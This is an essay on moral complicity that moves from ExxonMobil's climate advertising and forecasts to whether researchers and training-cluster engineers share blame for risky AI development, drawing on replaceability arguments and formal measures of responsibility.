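Most of the advertorials that took a position (81%) expressed only doubt. Mobil told readers in 1997 that "the science of climate change is too uncertain" to justify a plan that could damage economies. An ExxonMobil advertorial in 2000 used a graph of past sea temperatures from the scientist Lloyd Keigwin, who called this use "very misleading" because his data came from one part of the Atlantic.

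The 80% for internal documents depends on excluding some early doubts. Supran and Oreskes did not count doubts from 1990 or earlier about whether the planet was warming, or doubts from 1995 or earlier about the human cause, because the UN's climate panel had not yet settled those questions. Nearly all the internal documents come from before the panel's first report in 1990. Without this allowance, only 17% of them simply acknowledge human-caused warming, 22% doubt it and 61% do both. The allowance is reasonable, since scientists should have been unsure in 1982, but it obscures the uncertainty among Exxon's staff. They thought that carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet a good deal, and they doubted that anyone could detect the warming yet.

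Supran and Oreskes are less critical of the scientists than their study's reputation suggests. They conclude that the company did not suppress climate science and even contributed to it. Haroon Kheshgi, who joined Exxon in 1986, co-wrote 72% of the peer-reviewed papers they examined and also worked on the UN panel's reports. But few people read the papers. Half of them had 21 citations or fewer, while the advertorials reached millions of readers and cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars.

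Exxon's managers saw climate research as useful for publicity. In a 1978 memo they noted its "great public relations value", and in a 1982 letter they wrote that it would give Exxon the credentials "to speak with authority". By 1988 or 1989 the company's communications plan was to stress the uncertainty in the science. The scientists' honest work may therefore have helped the denial by making the company sound well informed.

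### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil's vice president for research, Vijay Swarup, published a reply in the same journal in 2020. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he argued that the study covered only a tiny share of the advertorials, from a collection that the campaign group Greenpeace had "cherry-picked". He also argued that the study compared Exxon's internal documents with advertisements by Mobil, then a separate company, and he cited a critical review of the method by the academic Kimberly Neuendorf.

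*Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) tested the charge about the sample by searching for more advertisements. It examined 1,448, most of which had nothing to do with climate change. Among those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed only doubt and 21% acknowledged human-caused warming. The gap is slightly smaller than in the original study but still very wide. Over the longer period from 1972 to 2009, the share expressing only doubt is lower, at 51%.

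A better objection is that Mobil bought its advertisements before it merged with Exxon, so it may not have known about Exxon's research. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) answers this by citing a 1983 Mobil report, which warned that doubling carbon dioxide might warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee in 2024, Supran added that scientists from both companies had belonged to an industry task force that shared climate research between 1979 and 1983. Mobil therefore had good access to the science when it bought its advertisements, and ExxonMobil continued to express doubt after the merger.

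This answers the objection as a defense of the companies, but not as a defense of every employee. An Exxon scientist in 1997 had no say over what Mobil published and no special duty to correct it. In 2000, the same scientist worked for the company that had misused Keigwin's graph. Anyone who wants to blame particular people has to consider that difference, which a finding that "ExxonMobil misled the public" leaves out.

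Both sides have interests in the dispute. ExxonMobil paid Neuendorf for her review and used it in its defence against lawsuits. Swarup's reply did not mention the payment. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study, and both of its authors have advised on some of the lawsuits against oil companies. These interests do not show which side is right about the documents, which anyone can read.

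### How good the forecasts were

In 2023, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined how accurate Exxon's science had been in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They gathered every temperature forecast they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Of the 16 they found, 12 came from models that the company's scientists had built or run themselves. They compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 or the forecast's final year, whichever came first.

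Ten of the 16 forecasts matched the observed warming within the margin of error. Of the other six, four predicted too little warming and two too much. Some documents gave several forecasts for different levels of emissions. If each set counts once, 10 of 12 matched. Correcting for actual greenhouse gas levels gives results between these two, so the paper puts accuracy at 63–83%. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in forecasts by academic and government scientists.

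They also gave each forecast a skill score. A score of 100% means a perfect match, and a score below zero means the forecast did worse than assuming no change. Forecasts of temperature over time from Exxon's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that nobody understood the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still calling the main causes of climate change uncertain.

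ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said the company's understanding had developed along with everyone else's and that its research had produced about 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed (Fortune, 2023). According to Scientific American, the company said the findings showed only that its scientists had kept pace with the field. Michigan Public (2023) noted that the company had not addressed the specifics of the study.

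This is a convincing defence of the scientists, and Supran and Oreskes had said much the same about them in 2017. But it makes Raymond harder to defend, because a company whose researchers had kept pace had less reason to tell the public that prediction was impossible.

The company could have made a better reply. The match with temperatures up to 2019 shows that the forecasts were good, but nobody in 1985 could have known that. If blame depends on what people could have expected at the time, as Lepora and Goodin hold, later accuracy adds nothing to it. The executives can be blamed because, when they spoke, their own scientists and nearly all outside experts were making similar forecasts. They would have been just as much to blame if the planet had warmed less than expected.

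New York's attorney general took ExxonMobil to trial in 2019 over what it had told investors about the costs of climate change, and the company won, according to the news report *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. But the case was about accounting and did not decide whether the advertisements had misled the public.

### The scientist who stays silent

A scientist who correctly measures a danger and publishes the result does not contribute to a deception just by doing so. If the company denies what it has measured, the measurement makes that denial a lie rather than a mistake, but producing the measurement does not help the company tell the lie.

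A scientist's silence can contribute more to a misleading advertisement than a copywriter's work does. Suppose a company plans to run such an advertisement. If its best-known scientist objected in public, there would be a 30% chance of stopping the advertisement or spoiling its effect. If the copywriter refused to write it, the chance would be only 5%. On Lepora and Goodin's measure, the scientist's silence has a centrality of 0.3 and the copywriter's work a centrality of 0.05. These figures are invented, but the order is plausible because the company could easily hire another copywriter, while few other people's objections would carry as much weight as a respected scientist's.

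Yet most people would blame the copywriter more, and I think they would be right if the copywriter knew or should have known that the advertisement was misleading.

Writing the false claim is part of deceiving people, so the copywriter is a co-principal, like the consultants who install a regime's biometric database. The silent scientist is at most a contributor. A copywriter in 1985 might honestly have believed that the science was unsettled. By 1997, two years after the UN panel recognised a human influence on the climate, that belief was much harder to excuse.

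A scientist's silence matters more when few other people could reveal the same facts. DeNoble's results were secret, so almost nobody outside Philip Morris could have supplied them. Exxon's scientists had published their findings, so any climatologist could contradict the advertisements, as Keigwin did. Silence also matters more when the company uses the scientist's reputation to support its public claims, as Exxon planned to do. A scientist in that position should at least object inside the company and refuse to lend their name to the denial. Someone who does so and loses the argument has a fair defence, even if they keep their job.

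### How far AI labs resemble these companies

AI labs also employ people to measure dangers, to market the product and to lobby. An evaluator whose lab hides a worrying test result is in much the same position as DeNoble, and outside testers face a similar question about whether they have a duty to publish. A lab could repeat ExxonMobil's pattern by publishing careful research on risk while its lobbyists tell legislators that the risk is too speculative to regulate.

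Critics do not usually accuse the AI labs of denying the danger outright. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. No tobacco executive of the 1960s did anything comparable. This makes it harder to accuse a lab of hiding the danger in general, though a lab could still hide a particular test result or accident.

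The jobs that deserve the most scrutiny also depend on what the wrong is. If it is deceiving the public, publicists and lobbyists are closely involved and engineers much less so. But admitting a risk does not give anyone permission to impose it on other people, so it can still be wrong to build something recklessly after admitting that it is dangerous. Engineers are more closely involved in that wrong, and a publicist who describes the danger truthfully may have little part in it.

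AI is more like oil than tobacco in the timing of its harms. Cigarettes were already killing people when the companies denied it, whereas the worst harms that critics fear from AI are forecasts. Most of what Exxon's scientists wrote about in 1982 was also a forecast, and they did not expect anyone to detect the warming before 1995. They could still have told the public what they told their managers, which was a range of likely outcomes and the reasons for doubt. Lab employees can do the same. But Exxon's scientists could work from the physics of carbon dioxide and check their results against many similar models, while experts on AI disagree about whether the worst outcomes are likely at all. An employee who doubts those outcomes may be sincere, and a publicist who repeats the doubts is not necessarily denying anything the lab knows.

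AI's benefits also make it more like oil than tobacco. Cigarettes had few benefits to weigh against the deaths they caused, while fossil fuels heated homes and powered hospitals, and AI already helps with medicine and research. Large benefits can justify selling a dangerous product, at least for a time. They are a much weaker justification for misleading people about the danger, because the public needs to know the danger to judge whether the benefits are worth it.

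## Resignations from AI labs and the argument that someone else would do the job

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage of training in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human beings, and "gambling with our lives".

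Ten months earlier the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had studied the risks of AI for about seven years, to help Anthropic decide what character and values its model Claude should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's whole future in double digits. He added that Anthropic might well cause the catastrophe, and that everyone who takes a job there should face that.

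Both men think that AI could kill everyone, that competition is making the labs reckless, and that companies and countries should slow down together. They disagree about what one person should do in the meantime. Many people in their position settle the question by saying that the work will go on with or without them.

### Whether the lab does wrong at all

Coxon objects to the race itself, in which companies openly expose everybody to a risk of death without asking them. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no emails, no examples and no proposals for new laws. Those omissions would be serious if he were alleging the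 sort of misconduct that Jeffrey Wigand reported at Brown & Williamson, but his charge does not depend on revealing a secret.

Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, leads its research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Hubinger answered Coxon's post by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Both claims are one person's judgment. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

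Even a 5% risk is far too high for the moderate view that Lawford-Smith describes, which allows only minor risks in pursuit of important ends. A lab therefore needs further justification. Carlsmith does not think medical and economic benefits are enough at present, for Anthropic or anyone else. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else will build it anyway.

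In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. It argued that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives': AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026). An engineer who says that someone else would take the job is making the same kind of defence, and it has the same weak points.

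The argument that someone else would do the job can be a good one. A patient is better off with a mediocre surgeon if the only other one available is worse. But a lab that keeps up with its rivals may make them work faster, whereas the mediocre surgeon has no such effect on the worse one.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team that built tools for its researchers, and left in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) grants that the company's leaders and staff sincerely want to do good, but argues that the problem comes from this wish. People who believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to behave well have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so any safety measure that might make it lose the lead seems dangerous to them. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on making models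 more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think it should push towards AI that improves itself.

The argument also depends on the competitors being bad. If Anthropic's staff thought better of OpenAI, they would find it harder to justify their own speed, so they have an incentive to keep thinking badly of it. Zarkesh adds that people who have built their identity on altruism find it painful to consider that their work may do harm. Coxon told Mills that during his four months at Anthropic there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

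Anthropic's staff may be right to distrust OpenAI, even if it is convenient for them to do so. Zarkesh explains why they would distrust OpenAI whatever it did more convincingly than why it deserves their trust. The letter's main evidence is that OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, a closely guarded measure of how well they predict text, without any assurance that other labs would do the same. Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may expect to gain from rules based on this measure. The letter also credits Anthropic with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which are sacrifices that a company that cared only about its lead would not have made.

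Whether Anthropic does wrong by racing thus depends on whether, without it, rivals would build superintelligence about as soon and be markedly more careless. Zarkesh doubts that they would build it as soon, since Anthropic has pushed the frontier itself and put pressure on OpenAI and Google. Nobody can rerun history to check, but the burden of proof should fall on the company because it is imposing the risk on people who have had no say. A lab that relies on this defence should also want a binding agreement to slow down, as an agreement would remove its only excuse for going fast.

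### Carlsmith's argument for joining

Carlsmith first asks whether Anthropic does more good than harm, and tentatively concludes that it does. A frontier lab can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as alignment research on the newest models, showing the public how models misbehave, and arguing for regulation with some authority. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh what it adds to the AI race. When he pictures the industry with and without Anthropic, he feels worse about the industry without it.

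He points out two weaknesses in this himself. Anyone who imagines a world without Anthropic also has to imagine what its staff would be doing instead, and many of them might be doing safety work elsewhere. He is also wary of stories in which Anthropic does the right thing in ways that cripple its business.

The second step is that even a harmful company may be the right place for a particular person. Carlsmith says that a new employee by default strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But the employee's own work can also counteract that harm, and sometimes outweigh it. A prison doctor, for example, may do good in a prison that ought not to exist. Carlsmith acknowledges that joining might still be impermissible even if the employee does good on balance. On this point he relies mostly on his intuition that people he knows, including Hubinger,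 are doing right by working on safety inside AI companies.

He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without Anthropic's approval, except when he writes about his own work there. He plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave. He also says that the company may one day have to drop out of the race on its own, though he wishes he were more confident that it would.

One commenter on Carlsmith's post found it incredible that someone could set out the full case against working at Anthropic and then go to work there. The commenter accused him of using convoluted reasoning to justify something he knew to be unconscionable. Another replied that Carlsmith disagreed about which arguments were stronger.

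The accusation of rationalising does not refute the argument, because people can have bad motives for believing a sound one. But it is a reason to look for weaknesses, and there are two. The intuition about Hubinger and others cannot persuade a critic, because the critic disputes whether they should be there. Carlsmith also says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but declines to discuss it. The same reader suggested that he could instead work as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Carlsmith's general answer is that a slowdown only buys time for safety research, so somebody has to do the research, and that people inside the labs can promote a slowdown too. He does not show that he in particular would achieve more inside.

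Carlsmith's case for joining also depends on his being hard to replace. He says he is especially well placed to work on Claude's character, but if the next candidate would do it equally well, his joining achieves little. An employee who argues that the harm would happen without them but the good would not has to explain the difference. Carlsmith can point out that thousands of people work on making models more capable, while only a few have spent years writing about the ethics of artificial minds. An ordinary engineer who hopes to be a good influence will find the difference harder to explain.

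### The chemist, the bandits and the bomber crews

In Bernard Williams's original 1973 story, George is a newly qualified chemist with poor health and small children, and he opposes chemical and biological warfare. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that works on it. George has a further reason to accept, because if he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

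If only outcomes matter, George should obviously accept the job. Williams objected mainly to the claim that this is obvious. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people will do if we don't, and that a theory that requires George to set aside his deepest convictions whenever doing so leads to better outcomes ignores his integrity.

Many safety-minded engineers get an offer much like George's. Williams gives them a reason to refuse it, but not a conclusive one, because George's refusal does nothing for the victims of a worse weapon. It matters more whether George could slow the research. A chemist who chooses his own experiments might be able to, but an engineer on a pretraining team has targets and colleagues, and the lab would soon notice slow work. A reluctant employee in that job would produce much the same thing as a zealot, so there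 is little reason to accept it just to keep the zealot out.

Two years later, Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* addressed the excuse directly. In his example, a hundred armed bandits find a hundred villagers eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The following week the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager could notice, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that when it takes a hundred acts to produce a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm.

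This answers the objection that one employee among thousands has no effect worth mentioning, but not the objection that someone else is waiting to take the job. If one bandit stays at home and a cousin goes instead, the villagers lose just as many beans.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports both sides of the argument. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. Members of the firing squad can therefore act wrongly even though no single bullet was needed. But he also described a rescue in which four people must stand on a platform to lift a hundred trapped miners to safety. You could be one of the four, or you could let a fifth person take your place and save ten other people on your own. You should save the ten, even though your "share" of the miners would have been twenty-five.

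People who want to do good should take replaceability seriously, so it would be strange to forbid them to consider it when they might do harm. But in the example of the miners, the rescuer can leave and do something better because a fifth person is available, whereas the lab employee cites the next candidate as a reason to stay. The analogy therefore gives an engineer whose work adds to the danger no reason to stay. For that, the engineer would need some good to do in the lab that nobody else would do.

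Christopher Kutz thinks it is a mistake to look for the difference that one person made. His main example, in *Complicity* (2000), is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which burned the centre of the city and killed about 25,000 people. More than a thousand aircraft took part, so any crew could truthfully say that the firestorm would have been as bad without them. Kutz still holds the crews accountable because they intentionally played their part in bombing the city. In his view, a person answers for what a group does together, however little their own part changed.

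Kutz's principle directly answers "it's happening anyway", the phrase Coxon warned his former colleagues against. But it also covers the cook in an AI company's canteen, who intentionally takes part in the company's work, and it does not by itself settle how much less the cook has to answer for. Applying the principle also depends on describing the shared project correctly. The crews meant to bomb Dresden, while engineers mean to build a model and hope that nobody gets hurt. If the wrong is exposing the world to a reckless risk, the engineers take part on purpose, because building the model is how the company does it. But if the wrong is a crime that a stranger later commits with the model, the engineers did not intentionally take part in it.

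### Measuring responsibility

Kutz's principle treats a bomber crew as accountable whether a thousand other planes flew or none. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that is sensitive to the number. They ask how many other things would have to change before a person's act became decisive. If that number is k, then:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

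Suppose eleven people vote on a motion and it passes 11–0. No single vote decided the result. But if five people had voted against, the motion would have passed 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have defeated it by switching sides. Five votes have to change before a single vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5 to begin with, k would be 0 and each of the six winning voters would have a responsibility of 1.

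On a team of 20 engineers running a project that needs 15, five colleagues would have to leave before one more departure stopped the work, so each engineer scores 1/6. If ten qualified applicants are waiting to fill vacancies, all ten would also have to say no, which brings the number of changes to fifteen and lowers each engineer's score to 1/16.

| Case | k | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Motion passes 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
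| Motion passes 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 engineers, 15 needed | 5 | 1/6 |
| The same team, with 10 applicants waiting | 15 | 1/16 |
| The same, but a hiring freeze would shut out all 10 | 6 | 1/7 |

As with centrality, replacements lower the score but never to zero. But the score also depends too much on how someone describes the situation. In the last row, it more than doubles because a hiring freeze counts as one change, while ten refusals count as ten.

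The measure also doesn't depend on how likely the changes are. If each of the other 19 engineers independently has a 10% chance of leaving, the chance that exactly five leave, which would make the twentieth decisive, is about 2.7%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about one in a million. Chockler and Halpern's measure is 1/6 in both cases. Lepora and Goodin's centrality would differ between them because it weights each possibility by its probability.

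The scores also are not shares of a total. Twenty engineers at 1/6 each add up to more than three, so a score of 1/6 does not mean a sixth of the blame. The example assumes that the project either runs or stops, but losing a few engineers would more often slow it down.

Chockler and Halpern use a second measure, blame, to account for what a person knew. Blame is the average of a person's responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which rifle holds the only live bullet. The man with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10. An engineer who thinks it equally likely that the team has five people to spare and that it has none would have a blame of 7/12, the average of 1/6 in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone who has never tried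 to find out how replaceable they are can't just assume the lower figure.

### The next candidate

The careers charity 80,000 Hours considers some jobs at frontier labs among the best available for people who want to reduce the risks of AI, but it gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that a lab which offers someone a job has usually judged them better than the next candidate, and being better at harmful work makes the harm worse. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent, in which case one more recruit increases the amount of work done rather than just taking a place someone else would have filled.

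Suppose a new engineer would speed up a team by 5% and the runner-up would speed it up by 4%. If the lab has one vacancy, taking the job adds 1%. If it has more vacancies than good applicants, it would have hired the runner-up as well, so taking the job adds the full 5%. When a lab fills a post by hiring from a competitor, the competitor is left one engineer short, so the industry may lose nearly a full person's work even though the first lab loses almost nothing.

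80,000 Hours reasons from how hiring works and does not measure what happens when someone turns a job down. Its argument is strongest for specialists whom every lab wants and weakest for junior staff competing with hundreds of similarly qualified applicants. It applies equally to good work, so it supports Carlsmith if he is right that his work reduces the risk. Finally, the charity argues that if you believe the work is harmful, common-sense morality gives you a strong reason not to do it yourself, even if someone else will. This point, which is close to Williams's view, does not require an estimate of what would happen if you turned the job down.

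### What employees can do together

A company that could replace any one of its employees may be unable to replace most of them at once, as events at OpenAI showed in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and soon more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed. Altman returned within days, under a mostly new board.

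OpenAI could have replaced almost any one of the signatories. Each would have scored close to zero on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, because hundreds of colleagues would have had to change their minds before one more resignation mattered. Yet hundreds did change their minds over a weekend, because of one another. The measure counts these as hundreds of separate changes, although a single letter brought them about.

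Staff might not be able to stop a dangerous training run in the same way. In the 2023 crisis, Microsoft had offered OpenAI's employees jobs, so they were threatening to continue the same work elsewhere. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt, and investors were pressing the board too. Employees who refused to build a model would have no such offer and would be acting against their own financial interests. Still, after 2023 it is hard for a lab's staff to maintain that they have no power over it, though they have not organised to use that power to stop a dangerous training run.

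*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed, warns that AI may soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories want the option to slow down later, but do not ask anyone to slow down now.

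It contains no threat, unlike the 2023 letter, and it did not set staff against their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, many people were cautious about being seen to sign. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267, nearly a quarter, had withheld their names, according to a copy of the list made on the day of publication by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*.

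Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive whom The Next Web quotes, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is fair to Amodei, who can halt a training run at his own company, but much less fair to an engineer who can only resign. An engineer, like one of the five dispatchers, has to win over the others first, and signing helps with that, though nobody who signed promised to refuse anything.

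Employees could go further by making a conditional pledge to stop certain work if, say, two thirds of the people doing it at every leading lab made the same pledge. Nobody would have to act alone, so the excuse that someone else would do the work would be much weaker.

Axios compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none raced. Some philosophers argue that in such a case you should act as you would want everyone in your position to act, which here would mean stopping. Carlsmith replies that this makes sense only if the others reason similarly, and that some companies seem determined to keep racing regardless. His reply is plausible for Anthropic as a company, but less plausible for a worker deciding whether to join a pledge, because the worker would not have to stop until enough others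 had agreed.

### How much a delay achieves

In November 2026 Anthropic, acting alone, postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, welcomed the delay but thought it far too small (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Using its own model, the group estimated that the postponement would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

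The six weeks cause a delay of only a few days, at least partly because other labs and Anthropic's smaller-scale research carry on. A rule that applied to every new AI model would cause a longer delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to examine a different proposal, under which labs would wait before using a new AI model for their own research. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. All of these numbers come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the contrast between them deserves more trust than any single figure.

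If a whole company's waiting delays the danger so little, one resignation must delay it even less. If an engineer's departure held up Anthropic's training by a full day, which few departures would, it would postpone the danger by one to two hours at the same ratio.

Glover's bandits show why a delay this small should not be treated as zero. If each year of delay lowered the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, two and a half days would lower it by about 0.007 points. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to about 550,000 deaths avoided on average, and the engineer's single day would account for about 13,000 of them. But the one percentage point is invented, and the result depends on it. 80,000 Hours notes that slowing down now could even make things worse, if computing power accumulates in the meantime and progress is faster and more dangerous when it resumes. A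 tiny effect on timing therefore doesn't show that the choice makes no difference, because with stakes this large it can justify either staying or leaving, depending on what one assumes about delay.

Resigning can also have effects besides the loss of labour. Anthropic can find someone else to do Coxon's pretraining work, but replacing him would not undo the publicity from his post, which had more than 150 million views within two days. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which Forlini thought made him more credible, though Coxon kept his stake in OpenAI. Hubinger, however, gave the public much the same warning about the danger and kept his job. Coxon himself urged lab researchers to "call for different conditions", and did not say that they had to resign first.

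## Training-cluster engineers and the work of a large training run

Jacob Coxon could not have pretrained anything without the engineers who kept the chips running. A lab would have no model to sell without such engineers, even though they do not choose what a model learns or who may use it, and many never meet a customer.

### How thousands of chips train one model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits people for the specific tasks they did in building the model, but does not disclose the model's size or training hardware. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) discloses both, and explains how the company trained a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on up to 16,384 chips.

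No single chip can hold a model that large, so the engineers first have to divide the work. At Meta, eight chips inside one server shared the arithmetic for each layer of the model. Sixteen of these groups held successive layers, so each piece of text passed through 128 chips. Another 127 sets of 128 chips worked on different text at the same time, for a total of 16,384 chips, and all 128 sets pooled their results after every step. The engineers arranged the work so that the chips exchanging the most data had the fastest links between them. Even after much tuning, the run used only about 41% of the chips' theoretical capacity for arithmetic.

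Because every chip waits for the others, one failure can force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days, faults in the chips and their memory caused 268 of Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions. At that rate a single chip would fail about once in nine years, but 16,384 of them produce about five failures a day. Software bugs, network cables and switches caused many of the other interruptions.

The engineers then have to find the fault. A broken chip or link often hangs the job without giving an error message. Meta's staff recorded every exchange between chips so they could trace where the job had stalled. A chip that returns wrong numbers without stopping is harder to catch, and this fault caused six of the interruptions. During the training of GPT-4.5, a rare software bug involving a basic function for adding numbers also caused silent errors, which took OpenAI's engineers a long time to isolate,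 according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

Engineers set the system to save checkpoints, copies of the model's state partway through training, so that a crash doesn't force them to start over. If Meta had saved one every hour, each crash would have wasted half an hour of training on average, or 16% of the 54 days across 419 crashes. Saving every ten minutes would have reduced the loss to under 3%. But the chips pause during a save, and thousands of them writing at once can overwhelm the storage system, so engineers also try to make each save faster.

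Training-cluster engineers measure their success by effective training time, the share of elapsed time that a run spends on useful training. Meta kept it above 90%.

### How much of the job software now does

For GPT-4's main pretraining, OpenAI credited ten people with "compute cluster scaling", eight with "hardware correctness" and 24 with "training run babysitting". Many names appear more than once. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, did both hardware correctness and babysitting, and another person who did both also led the execution of evaluations. We can therefore infer little about a person's power from their job title, since a new recruit and someone who helps run the company may do the same work.

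Meta's training run for Llama 3 stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, and 47 of those stops were planned. Only three stops needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system at TikTok's parent company that routinely finds faults and recovers from them. The system achieved 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 chips.

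Larger runs still created new problems. OpenAI had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one was big enough. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said he wanted a system for the next tenfold increase that would spare staff the "operational burden" of keeping such a run going, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes.

AI now does some of this engineering. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in designing, training and debugging its successors was a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)).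 These statements can both be true, because the 88% includes changes to which a person contributed very little and is not specific to the code that runs training clusters.

Automation makes an engineer's contribution harder to withdraw. Engineers who keep a run going by hand can stop helping by leaving, but any recovery software they wrote will keep restarting the run whether or not they still approve of it. A walkout during a run might also achieve little at first. Meta's run needed significant manual work only about once every 18 days, so it might have continued for a week or two without its engineers. Engineers would have more power before a run begins, because a larger cluster usually needs new engineering. For example, OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 with the systems it used for GPT-4.

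### An engineer who saves five days

Suppose a 100-day run spends 85% of its time on useful training, and an engineer raises this to 90%. The run needs 85 days of useful training either way, so its new length is:

85 ÷ 0.90 = 94.4 days

The engineer has shortened the run by about 5.6 days. On a cluster the size of Meta's, that frees 2.2 million chip-hours for other work. The lab could instead keep the run at 100 days and do 5.9% more training.

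At ByteDance's 97%, the same run would take 87.6 days. Later engineers could save only another 2.6 days, even with a perfect system. But a cluster with ten times as many chips would have about ten times as many failures, so just staying at 97% would take new work.

These 5.6 days would bring dangerous AI only six to ten hours closer, at the ratio that the AI Futures Project's estimate implies for Anthropic's postponement. But the lab can use the same improvement in every later run, including runs after the engineer has left. The calculation credits one person with a gain that a team would usually share.

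### Grading the job

If a stranger uses the finished model to break into a hospital's computers, the infrastructure team's work was central in the sense that the training run gave the model its abilities. That work was just as central to every good use of the model. The engineers bear little responsibility for the break-in, because after the run the lab decided to release the model, product staff decided what safeguards to put on it, and the intruder decided to attack.

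The engineer is much closer to the harm if the wrong is recklessly building a dangerous system. Training is how the lab builds the model, so nobody has to make a further choice before the model exists. The engineer also cannot use the defence of Drosihn, the acquitted technician, that he had no part in supplying the gas, because the engineer supplies the computing.

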